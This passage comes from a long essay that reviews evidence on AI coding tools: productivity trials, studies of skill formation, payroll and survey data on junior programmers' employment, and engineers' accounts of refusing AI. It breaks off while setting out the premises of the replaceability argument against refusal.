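Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI reduces eight of them to nine hours each and the other two to one hour each, so it saves 26% of the total time. If the programmer keeps those two out of the experiment, the measured saving is only 10%.

METR therefore thinks its figures probably understate the gain, but says it can't tell from the data by how much. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), filled in the missing programmers and tasks with deliberately generous guesses and estimated a speedup of about 20%. Some programmers who ran agents in parallel also couldn't say how long each task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

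The programmers who refused evidently expected to lose a lot by working without AI. They may have been wrong about how much time AI saved them, as the first group was, but some people in that group found that it made the work less tiring. An engineer who declines to use the tools could reasonably miss that, even if they saved no time.

### Agents at Microsoft

The best evidence on agents in everyday use comes from a study that was not randomised. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) covers tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026, when the company offered them Claude Code and an agent version of Copilot. The study used the output of engineers who never adopted either tool to estimate what early adopters would have produced without one. The adopters merged about 24% more pull requests (sets of changes added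 to the shared code) than estimated. They already had older versions of Copilot, so the 24% came on top of any gain from those.

The same engineers merged 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on at least five days than in weeks when they didn't use one. This result is harder to interpret because engineers with a lot of code to write have more reason to use the agent and would have merged more changes anyway. Murphy-Hill and colleagues, who disclose that they work for a company that sells these tools, treat it only as an association.

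| Study | How people got AI | Result with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Chance, by person | 56% less time | 21% to 89% less |
| Cui and colleagues | Chance, by person or team | 26% more tasks | About 6% to 46% more |
| Becker and colleagues | Chance, by task | 19% more time | 2% to 39% more |
| METR, returning developers | Chance, by task | 18% less time | 38% less to 9% more |
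| METR, new developers | Chance, by task | 4% less time | 15% less to 9% more |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Own choice | 24% more merged pull requests | 14.5% to 33.7% more |

The last column gives the range of effects that fit each study's data reasonably well, and most of the ranges are wide. The results are also on different scales. Finishing in 56% less time means doing 126% more work per hour, and finishing in 18% less time means doing 22% more.

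*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in the research on AI coding assistants, and a typical study used five. *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (Mohamed, Assi and Guizani, 2026) reviewed 39 studies published up to the end of 2024. Most reported benefits, but their results conflicted on whether AI improved code quality. Few of the studies followed developers for long or looked at whole teams.

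Both gaps matter because a quick gain can lead to trouble later. *Agentic Much?* (2026) describes a study in which open-source projects that adopted Cursor sped up for the first two months, while their code became more complex and automatic checks flagged more problems. At Microsoft, the gain in merged pull requests lasted the full four months, but that count doesn't measure how hard the code will be to maintain.

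### Support staff and office workers

In the best-known study outside programming, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed customer support workers whose company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. According to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), productivity rose by 14–15% on average and by 34% among novices. Cui and colleagues point out that the company introduced the assistant in stages and didn't assign it at random, so the evidence is a little weaker than a randomized trial's.

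That result does not support the retailer's plan to cut its support team from 40 people to six. In the study, a person handled every conversation. If each member of the team resolved 15% more messages, the retailer would still need about 35 people. The manager is counting on a system that answers most customers by itself, so he or she would need evidence from a trial of that system.

Gains for general office work look smaller. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a large field experiment with the AI tools in Microsoft's office programs. Workers who used them finished documents 12% faster and spent half an hour less on email each week. That email saving is little more than 1% of a full working week, which is hardly enough for an employer to dismiss anyone.

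### What people learn when AI does the work

AI often speeds up inexperienced workers the most, but they also have the most left to learn. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 developers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. Half could use a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

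The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance, but did clearly worse on the quiz. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The paper also describes the gap as 17%, but its reported difference of 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and probably learned from having to fix them unaided.

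How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Four participants who had it write all the code averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, nearly as high as the group without AI, and took about 22 minutes, compared with 25 for that group. These groups are very small, and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been more eager to learn. Still, the result supports using AI carefully more than it supports avoiding it.

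Shen and Tamkin tested a chat assistant, and expected an agent to harm learning more because it requires even less of the user. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing that. In the study, 54 computer science students built a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. One group used an agent that edited their code, while the other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

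Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about their own code. Everyone then had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. The agent group did little better than the other group, even though it started with better code.

With the agent, students who knew little about web programming produced first versions as accurate as those of students who knew a lot, though the students who knew more still understood their code better. An employer who looks only at finished work might miss this difference until something breaks. That would weaken experienced engineers' bargaining position, even if their experience is still as useful as before.

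Most students preferred the agent anyway. One asked "What's the point of learning all this" if AI can build the page. If agents become reliable enough that nobody has to check or repair their work, someone who only wants a working page may have no good reason to learn. But as long as employers hold engineers responsible for what an agent produces, they need engineers who can tell when its work is wrong.

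Other studies suggest that AI can also teach. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test without AI. The improvement was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, and most of it lasted at least a week. The same overview cites trials with 1,222 participants in total, in which AI improved immediate performance but harmed later unaided work, especially among those who asked for solutions.

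The support workers also seem to have learned from their assistant. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that those who had used it stayed faster during outages, when it gave them no suggestions. Reading a good reply and deciding whether to send it may teach more than accepting code without reading it.

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether a junior engineer who relies on agents becomes a worse senior engineer. If that happens, employers get faster work now, while the engineers suffer much of the harm later. This gives junior staff a reason to ask for time to work things out themselves, and gives employers that expect to need senior engineers a reason to agree.

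### Forty-five times as much code

Company figures can be far larger than those in the trials. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 filing that daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level, while the Microsoft engineers merged 24% more pull requests. The two companies count different things, so comparing these numbers is of little use for judging which engineers are more productive. Anthropic's figure also compares two periods, and its staff, projects and tools changed between them. A trial would compare engineers with and without Claude in the same months.

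Engineers write code to get a result, and more code can be worse. If the retailer's support system could be written in 10,000 lines or 100,000, customers might get the same replies from either version, but the longer one would probably be harder to repair. In METR's first experiment, programmers wrote 47% more lines per hour of expected work when they could use AI, even though their tasks took longer. Some of the extra lines may have been useful, such as added tests, but anyone who judged output by volume would have mistaken a slowdown for a large gain.

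Writing code is also only part of the job. Suppose it takes 40% of an engineer's week, and finding out what users need, reviewing changes and fixing faults take the rest. An agent that wrote all the code instantly would let the engineer finish at most 67% more work, however many lines it produced. For a larger gain, agents would have to take over some of the other 60%. They may be doing so at Anthropic, but no one can tell from a count of lines.

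A measure of value would have to start with the users, for example by counting how many customers' problems the support system resolves or estimating how much consumer surplus a new feature creates. Neither the trials nor the company figures do this. The companies' code-volume figures almost certainly exaggerate the gain, while the trials may understate it for late 2026 because they tested older tools than engineers use now.

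### The end of decomp.dev

AI has given some people something they wanted, and taken something away from others, in the hobby of reconstructing video games' source code, the readable version that programmers write. Companies usually sell games without it, and hobbyists try to work it out from the finished game, which makes old games easier to fix or adapt to new machines. A single game could take a team of volunteers years, but by October 2026 hobbyists were using AI to do it far more quickly.

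TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that decompilation suits agents well because a computer can check the reconstructed code against the original game, so an agent can keep trying until the two match. The freelancers' web server also came with automatic tests, but much of what METR's programmers had to get right wasn't in any written instructions. Agents probably save the most time where a computer can check whether they have succeeded.

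On October 15, 2026, decomp.dev, a site for hobbyists who reverse-engineer video games, announced that it was closing. According to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026), the site blamed AI for breaking the community side of the work.

The volunteers had a hard problem to solve together, and other people who understood how hard it was. Gheaus and Herzog count skill, community and recognition among the goods of work, and the volunteers lost some of these without losing a job. Because they were unpaid, the simple economic model would include the players' gain but not this loss. Players might still value the games more than the volunteers valued the hobby, but they can't easily compensate the volunteers, because money wouldn't bring back a shared project that no longer needs doing.

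### The people in neither group

A good trial can measure how much faster people finish a set task with a particular tool, which helps an engineer judge what they would lose by refusing it and whether a manager's promised savings are plausible. But the trial doesn't show who will benefit from the time saved. If a ten-hour task now takes eight, the engineer might go home early or take on more work, or the employer might cut staff or lower its prices. Peng and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it was unclear how gains like theirs would be distributed, and none of the later trials measured this.

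Trials also can't detect displacement, because everyone in them already has work. Cui and colleagues compared developers who had Copilot with coworkers who didn't. If the companies later hired fewer graduates because their existing staff could do more, the graduates they didn't hire would not appear in either group.

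## What has happened to programmers' employment

The evidence on displacement comes from payrolls, government surveys and online CVs. These cover far more people than the productivity trials, but nobody chose at random which firms or occupations would get AI, so a drop in employment may have another cause. Many of the studies also group programmers with workers in other occupations with high AI exposure, such as customer service. AI exposure is a score for how many of an occupation's tasks current AI can do or speed up.

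### Young workers on American payrolls

The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. The study sorts occupations into fifths by AI exposure and tracks employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

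Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. If the exposed occupations had started with 1,000 young workers, they would now have 890, compared with 1,100 if they had grown as fast as the others. The shortfall of 210 is 19% of 1,100, which is the study's main result. About half of the shortfall comes from jobs that disappeared, and the rest from growth that didn't happen. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

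The first version of the study, from August 2025, reported a 13% relative decline, and the November version (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) raised this to 16%. Both figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for shocks to individual firms, so that trouble at one employer wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of AI. The 19% figure compares growth rates without that adjustment. By that measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by four points, not the six that comparing 19% with 13% would suggest.

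The researchers prefer the plain measure because it requires no modelling choices. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) also reports that the adjusted estimates became more sensitive to the details of the model after the researchers improved their data processing. Those estimates still point to a decline, but its size is less certain than earlier versions suggested.

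The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Separations, which include dismissals and resignations, have become rarer since 2022, and among young workers they fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. Base pay has barely diverged, but it excludes bonuses and shares, which are a large part of many programmers' pay.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people tend to give Claude whole tasks. Their employment didn't follow the same pattern in occupations where people mostly use Claude to learn, check their work or improve a draft. A general slump wouldn't obviously produce that difference.

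The main weakness of the payroll data is that ADP's customers don't represent the whole economy. The firms in the sample are larger than average, and their total employment grew by 6.3% over the period, about twice the national rate. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was only 2.2 percentage points by 2024, small enough to be due to chance, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data over the same years. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the difference. In professional, information and financial services, which employ many programmers, the gaps in the two sources are nearly the same, at 21 and 23 points.

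### A slowdown in programming jobs

In *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), Federal Reserve Board economists Crane and Soto counted people in occupations where programming is an important skill. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate. This group makes up about 3.7% of American workers, according to The Decoder's *US programmer job growth nearly halved since ChatGPT launched, Fed study finds*.

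Crane and Soto estimated how many coders there would be if they had kept a constant share of each industry's staff. If an industry shrinks by 10%, one would expect it to lose 10% of its coders and 10% of its accountants. Any further loss of coders is specific to them. After this adjustment, coder employment was growing about 3% a year more slowly than before ChatGPT, but it was still growing. The method can't separate AI from anything else that affected coders more than their colleagues, and the survey doesn't record which employers use AI.

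The overall number combines different trends for experienced and less experienced programmers. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported in October that US software listings had risen 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles, while young developers' employment had fallen 20%. Listings are an unreliable measure of hiring, because AI makes it easier to advertise jobs that employers don't seriously intend to fill. But both figures are consistent with firms still wanting programmers, and increasingly wanting experienced ones.

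Optimists mostly point to total employment. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that demand for software is elastic enough that higher productivity has increased the number of developers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) titled their June essay *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. The Federal Reserve figures support the first half of that title for the profession as a whole, but the second half is a forecast. A profession can also be very hard to enter even while it grows.

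One reason employment hasn't changed more may be that somebody has to check the extra code. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examined 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted coding assistants or agents at different times. Both tools raised coding productivity, but the gains didn't fully carry through to software output or employment. With agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. That bottleneck protects experienced reviewers' jobs for now, but could ease if agents get better at reviewing code.

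### Do the firms that adopt AI hire fewer juniors?

If AI is responsible, junior hiring should fall most at the firms that use it. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, tested this with LinkedIn CVs from about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. Only 3.7% of the firms were adopters, but they had about 16% of the jobs.

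Junior employment followed parallel trends from 2015 to 2022 at firms that adopted AI and firms that didn't. It then started to fall at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. The trend in senior employment didn't change. In the May 2026 version of the paper, Hosseini and Lichtinger again attribute the decline mainly to slower hiring. Employment fell most for juniors from mid-ranking universities and less for those from the most and least prestigious ones.

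The decline began in early 2023, about two years before coding agents came into wide use. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for work they expected AI to do soon. If so, graduates can lose out on jobs before AI is able to do them. They add that the decline could be temporary if firms overestimated AI, though AI's progress since then makes a full reversal less likely. The early start could also mean that something else was reducing junior hiring at the same firms. Another weakness is that the study's measure of adoption misses firms whose staff use AI without a specialist to install it.

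In Denmark, by contrast, workers who used chatbots fared no differently up to December 2024 from similar workers who didn't. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, and linked the answers to official data on pay and hours. Their estimates rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2%. Early-career employment in exposed occupations did decline in Denmark, but the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

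The two studies may disagree because they define adoption differently. Letting staff use a chatbot is a much smaller step than hiring someone to rebuild the firm's work around AI. The Danish comparison would also miss an effect that reached every employer at once, such as firms with and without chatbots putting off hiring to see what AI could do. The data end before coding agents became common, so they are poor evidence about programming in late 2026.

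Other results suggest an effect on juniors. Raymond and Dillon, for example, found that firms hired fewer technical staff after adopting a coding assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a British study in which highly exposed firms slowed their hiring, particularly for junior positions. It also describes research on freelancers in which demand for writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine learning programming rose 24%.

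### Why the national figures look calm

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, which is low by historical standards, although HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* also describes stalled hiring. A 19% gap among young workers is compatible with low overall unemployment. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the more exposed occupations in 2022, so the gap is about 1% of all jobs in the sample. Many of the people affected will also have found other work.

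The same arithmetic limits what the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, could have detected when it measured how quickly the mix of occupations in the United States was changing. Its researchers' Brookings article, *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, describes a broadly stable labour market over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. According to Datamation's *AI Hasn't Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025), the mix was changing somewhat faster than in the past, but had started to do so before AI was widespread. An early 2026 update, summarised in Briefly's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*, still showed no massive disruption, and people from jobs highly exposed to AI weren't staying unemployed for longer. This is good evidence against mass unemployment, but if a tenth of all programming jobs vanished, the occupational mix would shift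 by less than half a percentage point.

Unemployment rates have a similar limitation. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 among the least exposed. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

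Graduate unemployment can look normal even when people who trained as programmers are doing worse than they would have a few years earlier, because a computer science graduate who works in a shop counts as employed. The Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) compared graduates by subject and found that employment among those from the most AI-exposed majors was initially down 5 percentage points and their earnings were down 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

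Counts of AI layoffs rely on employers' own explanations. According to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. The true number could be higher or lower. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because that sounds better to investors than falling sales, or they may use AI to cut staff and give another reason. Amazon cut more than 30,000 roles between October 2025 and early 2026 while investing heavily in AI, but blamed bureaucracy.

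A layoff count also misses people who were never hired. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. The researchers attribute the gap to people never being hired and name AI as a possible cause. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The 1.5 million estimate assumes that white-collar employment would otherwise have kept growing at its earlier pace. It also covers many occupations besides programming, and it is not a count of jobs lost to AI.

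### Interest rates, over-hiring, tax and offshoring

Several other changes affected technology employers at about the time ChatGPT was released. Researchers usually test an alternative cause by adjusting for it, or by checking whether the pattern persists where that cause should have no effect.

| Rival cause | How it could reduce junior hiring | How researchers tested it | What remains uncertain |
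|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | Rates rose from March 2022, making expansion more expensive | Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to rates, and the gap between the most and least exposed fifths stayed at about 18 points | The sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods |
| Pandemic over-hiring | Technology firms took on too many people and then stopped recruiting | Hosseini and Lichtinger compared adopters with other firms in the same industry and quarter | Adopters may have over-hired more than their competitors |
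| Tax rules | From 2022, US firms could no longer deduct all their software development costs at once | Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology firms and computer occupations, and the gap barely changed | Programmers could still have suffered from the tax change |
| Offshoring and remote work | Firms can send remote work abroad, and juniors may learn less at home | Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the gap in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller | Most programming can be done remotely |

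These tests make it unlikely that any single rival explanation accounts for the pattern across all exposed occupations, but they are much less informative about programmers. Results that exclude programmers show that bank tellers and receptionists have a similar problem. They can't show why a software firm cancelled its graduate intake. Crane and Soto's adjustment has the same limitation, because the 2022 tax rule made programmers more expensive relative to their colleagues in accounts, and so would look like a shock specific to programmers.

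The timing is slight evidence against interest rates or taxes as the main cause. If either were, hiring should have started to recover, perhaps with a delay. But the Stanford gap kept widening after Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic software development in July 2025. It also widened after interest rates had peaked, a point that *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) discusses.

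Other timing evidence, such as that in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), counts against AI as the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that part of the decline was a return to normal. In their longer sample, young workers in the most exposed jobs gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed jobs between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the pandemic boom, which was over by late 2022. The other 17 took the most exposed jobs below their 2018–19 level relative to the least exposed, and are harder to explain by over-hiring.

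Education is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Jobs exposed to AI mostly go to graduates, so a problem that affected young graduates in general, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, would look like an effect of AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halves from 18 points to 9. This adjustment may be right, or it may remove part of the real effect, since AI is especially good at the textbook knowledge that degrees certify. Remote work is another explanation still in dispute. Fairlie and Wu found some link between graduate unemployment and remote work in 2026, and another team found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI exposure.

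AI has probably reduced junior hiring in programming, by an amount nobody has measured well. There is much less evidence that it has pushed experienced programmers out of their jobs. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, by Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), uses unemployment insurance claims to follow AI-related job loss in the state, and may provide an early warning if more experienced programmers lose their jobs to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite related work by the same team as suggestive evidence of more layoffs among AI-exposed graduates.

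### The telephone operators

*Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, examines an earlier case in which a machine took over most of an occupation. In the early twentieth century, connecting telephone calls by hand was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, the telephone company AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half of the country's network. Cities switched at different times, so Feigenbaum and Gross could compare places that had lost their operators with places that still had them. They also traced individual women from one census to the next.

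Ten years after their city switched, operators who had been in the job at the time were more likely than operators elsewhere to be in lower-paying occupations or out of work. But women who reached working age after the switch were about as likely to have a job as earlier cohorts had been, because secretarial work and lower-paid service work grew as operating declined.

This is encouraging for people who haven't yet chosen a career, but it may not apply to AI. An automatic switchboard only connected calls, so unlike a language model, it couldn't do any of the secretarial work that young women took up instead. The later cohorts did well because other occupations were growing, but white-collar employment in the United States is now shrinking.

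### What a layoff costs

Later research explains why the operators who lost their jobs did so badly. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed Pennsylvania workers who had spent at least six years at one firm. Several years later, those who lost their jobs in mass layoffs were still earning about 25% less than they otherwise would have. Most had found new jobs, but at lower pay.

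Laid-off workers lose more pay when unemployment is high. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimated in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011) that men with several years' service who lost their jobs in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous pay over the next two decades if national unemployment was below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years' pay if it was above 8%. Sullivan and von Wachter found that death rates among long-serving men rose by at least half in the year after a layoff.

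Much of this evidence comes from men who had been with one employer for years, often in manufacturing. Software engineers change employers more often and have usually found new jobs more easily, so a typical layoff may reduce their earnings less. But a layoff caused by new technology may reduce earnings more. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (2023), Carter Braxton and Bledi Taska attribute 45% of the average fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. When jobs in someone's old occupation start to require skills they don't have, they move to a lower-paid occupation where they can still use their existing skills. An engineer who refuses to learn coding agents and is then laid off could have to make the same move.

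People who start their careers in a bad job market earn less too, but they tend to recover. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz (2012) found that Canadian men who graduated in a typical recession earned about 9% less at first. The loss halved within five years and disappeared within ten.

### Who has most reason to resist

An experienced programmer would lose more from displacement than a graduate would, but so far the graduate is more likely to be displaced. As a rough calculation, suppose the 13% fall in earnings among the most exposed graduates fades at the Canadian rate, for a total loss of about 65% of one year's starting pay. If a layoff costs an experienced engineer 1.4 years' pay, the engineer's expected loss relative to pay would equal the graduate's if the chance of a layoff were 46%. For an engineer who earns twice a graduate's salary, the expected losses would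 be equal in dollars at a 23% chance. There is no evidence in the employment data that experienced programmers in general face a risk anywhere near that high, though those at particular firms may.

Graduates and would-be programmers currently have the strongest grievance. Rules about recruitment, such as a promise to keep hiring a certain number of juniors, would help them most. A ban on layoffs would mainly protect the people displacement has affected least. Graduates who can't find a first job have no employer to bargain with, so someone else would have to make these demands for them.

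Experienced engineers have more reason to protect themselves against job loss than to try to stop the adoption of AI tools. Each faces a fairly small risk of a very large loss, which severance pay, long notice and paid retraining would reduce. This assessment would change quickly if agents took over code review, or if a recession left thousands of engineers looking for work at once. Waiting until layoffs begin to seek these protections would be a poor strategy, because engineers have less bargaining power once their employer no longer needs them.

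The retailer's 34 support staff are in a worse position than either group. They would lose jobs they already hold, as the telephone operators did, and similar jobs may be hard to find because young workers' employment in customer service has fallen.

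## Whether one engineer's refusal changes anything: surveys, personal accounts and the argument

Most programmers now use AI, many of them willingly and some because their employers insist. Those who refuse often hear that refusing is pointless because the work will go ahead without them.

### Use, trust and pressure

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) collected 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Of the 14,428 respondents who answered a question about AI tools, 62% viewed them favourably and about 22% unfavourably. According to the site's October summary, *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 73% of those who use coding assistants or agents do so every day.

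Stack Overflow also reports that trust in AI's output rose from 31% to 87% in a year, but the answer options may explain much of the increase. The 87% includes the 48% of respondents who trust AI when they can easily verify the output and the 16% who trust it only for low-risk tasks. A cautious engineer could choose either of those and still say "no" to a plain question about trusting AI. Only 6.6% trust it for many tasks, including important decisions. The respondents were volunteers, and fewer than half of them answered these two questions, so the percentages may not hold for programmers in general.

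An October survey by the software company Adaptavist had gloomier results. Sugue (2026), in *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure*, reports that 52% of the 1,000 developers surveyed use AI more than necessary in order to meet their organisation's expectations. Nearly half said employers judge them on how much they use AI rather than on the quality of their work. Given the choice, 41% would remove AI agents from the workforce entirely.

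The two surveys reached different people and asked different questions, but the 62% and 41% figures could both be right. An engineer may enjoy finishing early with an agent and also expect employers to hire fewer engineers once everyone has one. An engineer who gave up the agent while others kept theirs would lose the benefit without preventing the harm, so the same person could use an agent every day and still vote to abolish them.

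Estimates of how many people fear for their jobs also depend on the question asked. *How tech workers are feeling in 2026* (Segal and Rachitsky, 2026) surveyed designers, managers and founders as well as engineers. The 6000 in the headline of ZDNET's *The top AI fear for 6000 tech pros isn't losing their jobs* (2026) is the sample size.

| Survey | Worry | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Segal and Rachitsky | Losing my job to AI | 22% |
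| Segal and Rachitsky | Losing my job, cause unspecified | About 40% |
| Segal and Rachitsky | Having to do more for the same pay | 51% |
| Adaptavist, reported by Sugue | Losing my job if I don't use AI | 37% |
| Adaptavist, reported by Sugue | More anxious about my long-term career because of AI expectations | 54% |

The 37% fear the consequences of refusing, so they have a reason to use AI whatever they think of it. High usage is therefore weak evidence of approval. In Segal and Rachitsky's survey, 49% felt "amplified" by AI, while 19% felt less valuable or less sure of where they stood. The share with significant burnout rose from 44.7% to 55.7% in a year. Bilić Arar (2026), in *Engineers grieve a job that no longer exists*, attributes engineers' burnout to a changed professional identity, not to their workload.

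The surveys help in judging what engineers might lose by refusing and how many others might join them, but they don't settle whether engineers ought to resist. The answers are about engineers' own working lives, and a tool can be pleasant to use and still be bad for somebody else. The retailer's 34 support staff didn't take part, nor did most of the customers who might get cheaper service. Even if every engineer approved of AI, that wouldn't settle the question, just as a poll of factory owners wouldn't settle whether child labour is acceptable.

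### What refusing was like for two programmers

In *I'm done using AI*, Brett (2026), a lead engineer who has programmed for 20 years, describes telling management early in 2025 that AI was often wrong and didn't speed up the work. The managers then went to a conference, came back convinced, and soon required staff to use AI. Brett used it in earnest for more than a year. By mid-2026, Claude Code could take a list of tasks and build a substantial project without Brett editing a line.

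Brett stopped using AI tools in August. With them, the work went faster and took almost no thought, which was much of the problem. Brett had stopped learning, had become depressed, and could no longer explain exactly how the software worked without asking the AI. In the post, Brett also objects to AI's effects on society and the environment. Brett wondered whether software engineering would still exist in a few years and whether to become an electrician, but protecting jobs wasn't the main motive, so the refusal was only partly resistance to being replaced.

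The same is true of Frans Skarman, who develops Spade, a language for designing computer chips. His objections are mostly about maintenance, skill and ethics. In *The Horrors Persist but So Do I… For now*, he describes a conference where he and a friend exchanged an exhausted nod when a speaker supposed that everyone was using language models by now. He had used part of his own talk to encourage other sceptics, and spent much of the event defending his scepticism instead of enjoying other people's projects. A dispute over banning AI-written contributions to Surfer, another of his projects, badly damaged his relationship with his co-maintainer, who had been his PhD adviser.

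Skarman admits that AI gets results and that the first few months of work on a project can now be done in days. He still thinks AI-written code will be hard to maintain, but worries that this belief rests more on hope than on evidence. He considers himself lucky, because some of his friends would risk their jobs by refusing.

Two blog posts can't establish how often people lose friends or income by refusing. Programmers with secure jobs can publish their objections at less risk, so the accounts probably leave out the worst financial losses. They do show that refusing can harm people even when nobody is fired. Colleagues' use of language models may add to the isolation. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 119 practitioners, found that some turned to the models ahead of documentation or their peers.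 An engineer who wants to talk a problem through may therefore have fewer people to do it with.

### Two people who share the worry but advise against refusing

Salvatore Sanfilippo created Redis, a widely used database, and blogs as antirez. In January 2026, he reported that Claude Code had taken about 20 minutes to reproduce work on Redis that he had done over the previous weeks. He worries about programmers who will be fired, and doesn't know whether companies will use AI to build more or to cut salaries. But he thinks nobody can control events by refusing to take part, and that skipping AI won't help a programmer's career. He recommends voting for governments that will support people who lose their jobs, and expects the pressure for such support to grow as more people are fired.

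The programmer Alice Cecile is much more hostile to AI. In *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough* (2026), Cecile accuses AI companies of threatening to displace billions of workers with no regard for their future. Cecile respects people who refuse to be complicit and grants that boycotts and regulation might help, but argues that they won't be enough, because people can't "uninvent" AI or boycott it out of existence.

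That is almost certainly right about abolishing AI, because too many companies and governments want it, and any firm that gives it up loses customers to its rivals. But a boycott that fails to abolish a technology can still win better terms for the people the technology displaces. The retailer's staff need notice and some money from their employer, which they could get without AI being abolished.

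Sanfilippo is probably right that most programmers who avoid AI will harm their careers, at least where employers measure AI use. It is harder to say whether refusal can affect events, but his own remedy is voting, and a single vote hardly ever decides an election. If having little effect is a good enough reason not to refuse, it is also a good enough reason not to vote. Anyone who thinks voting is worthwhile, because many votes together matter or because citizens should do their part, has to consider whether the same reasons apply to refusing.

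### The replaceability argument

The replaceability argument is that one engineer's refusal changes nothing because someone else will do the work. It has three premises when applied to the retailer's engineer.

1. If the engineer refuses, someone else will build the support system just as soon and in just the same way.
2. If that happens, the 34 support staff will be no better off than if the engineer had built it.
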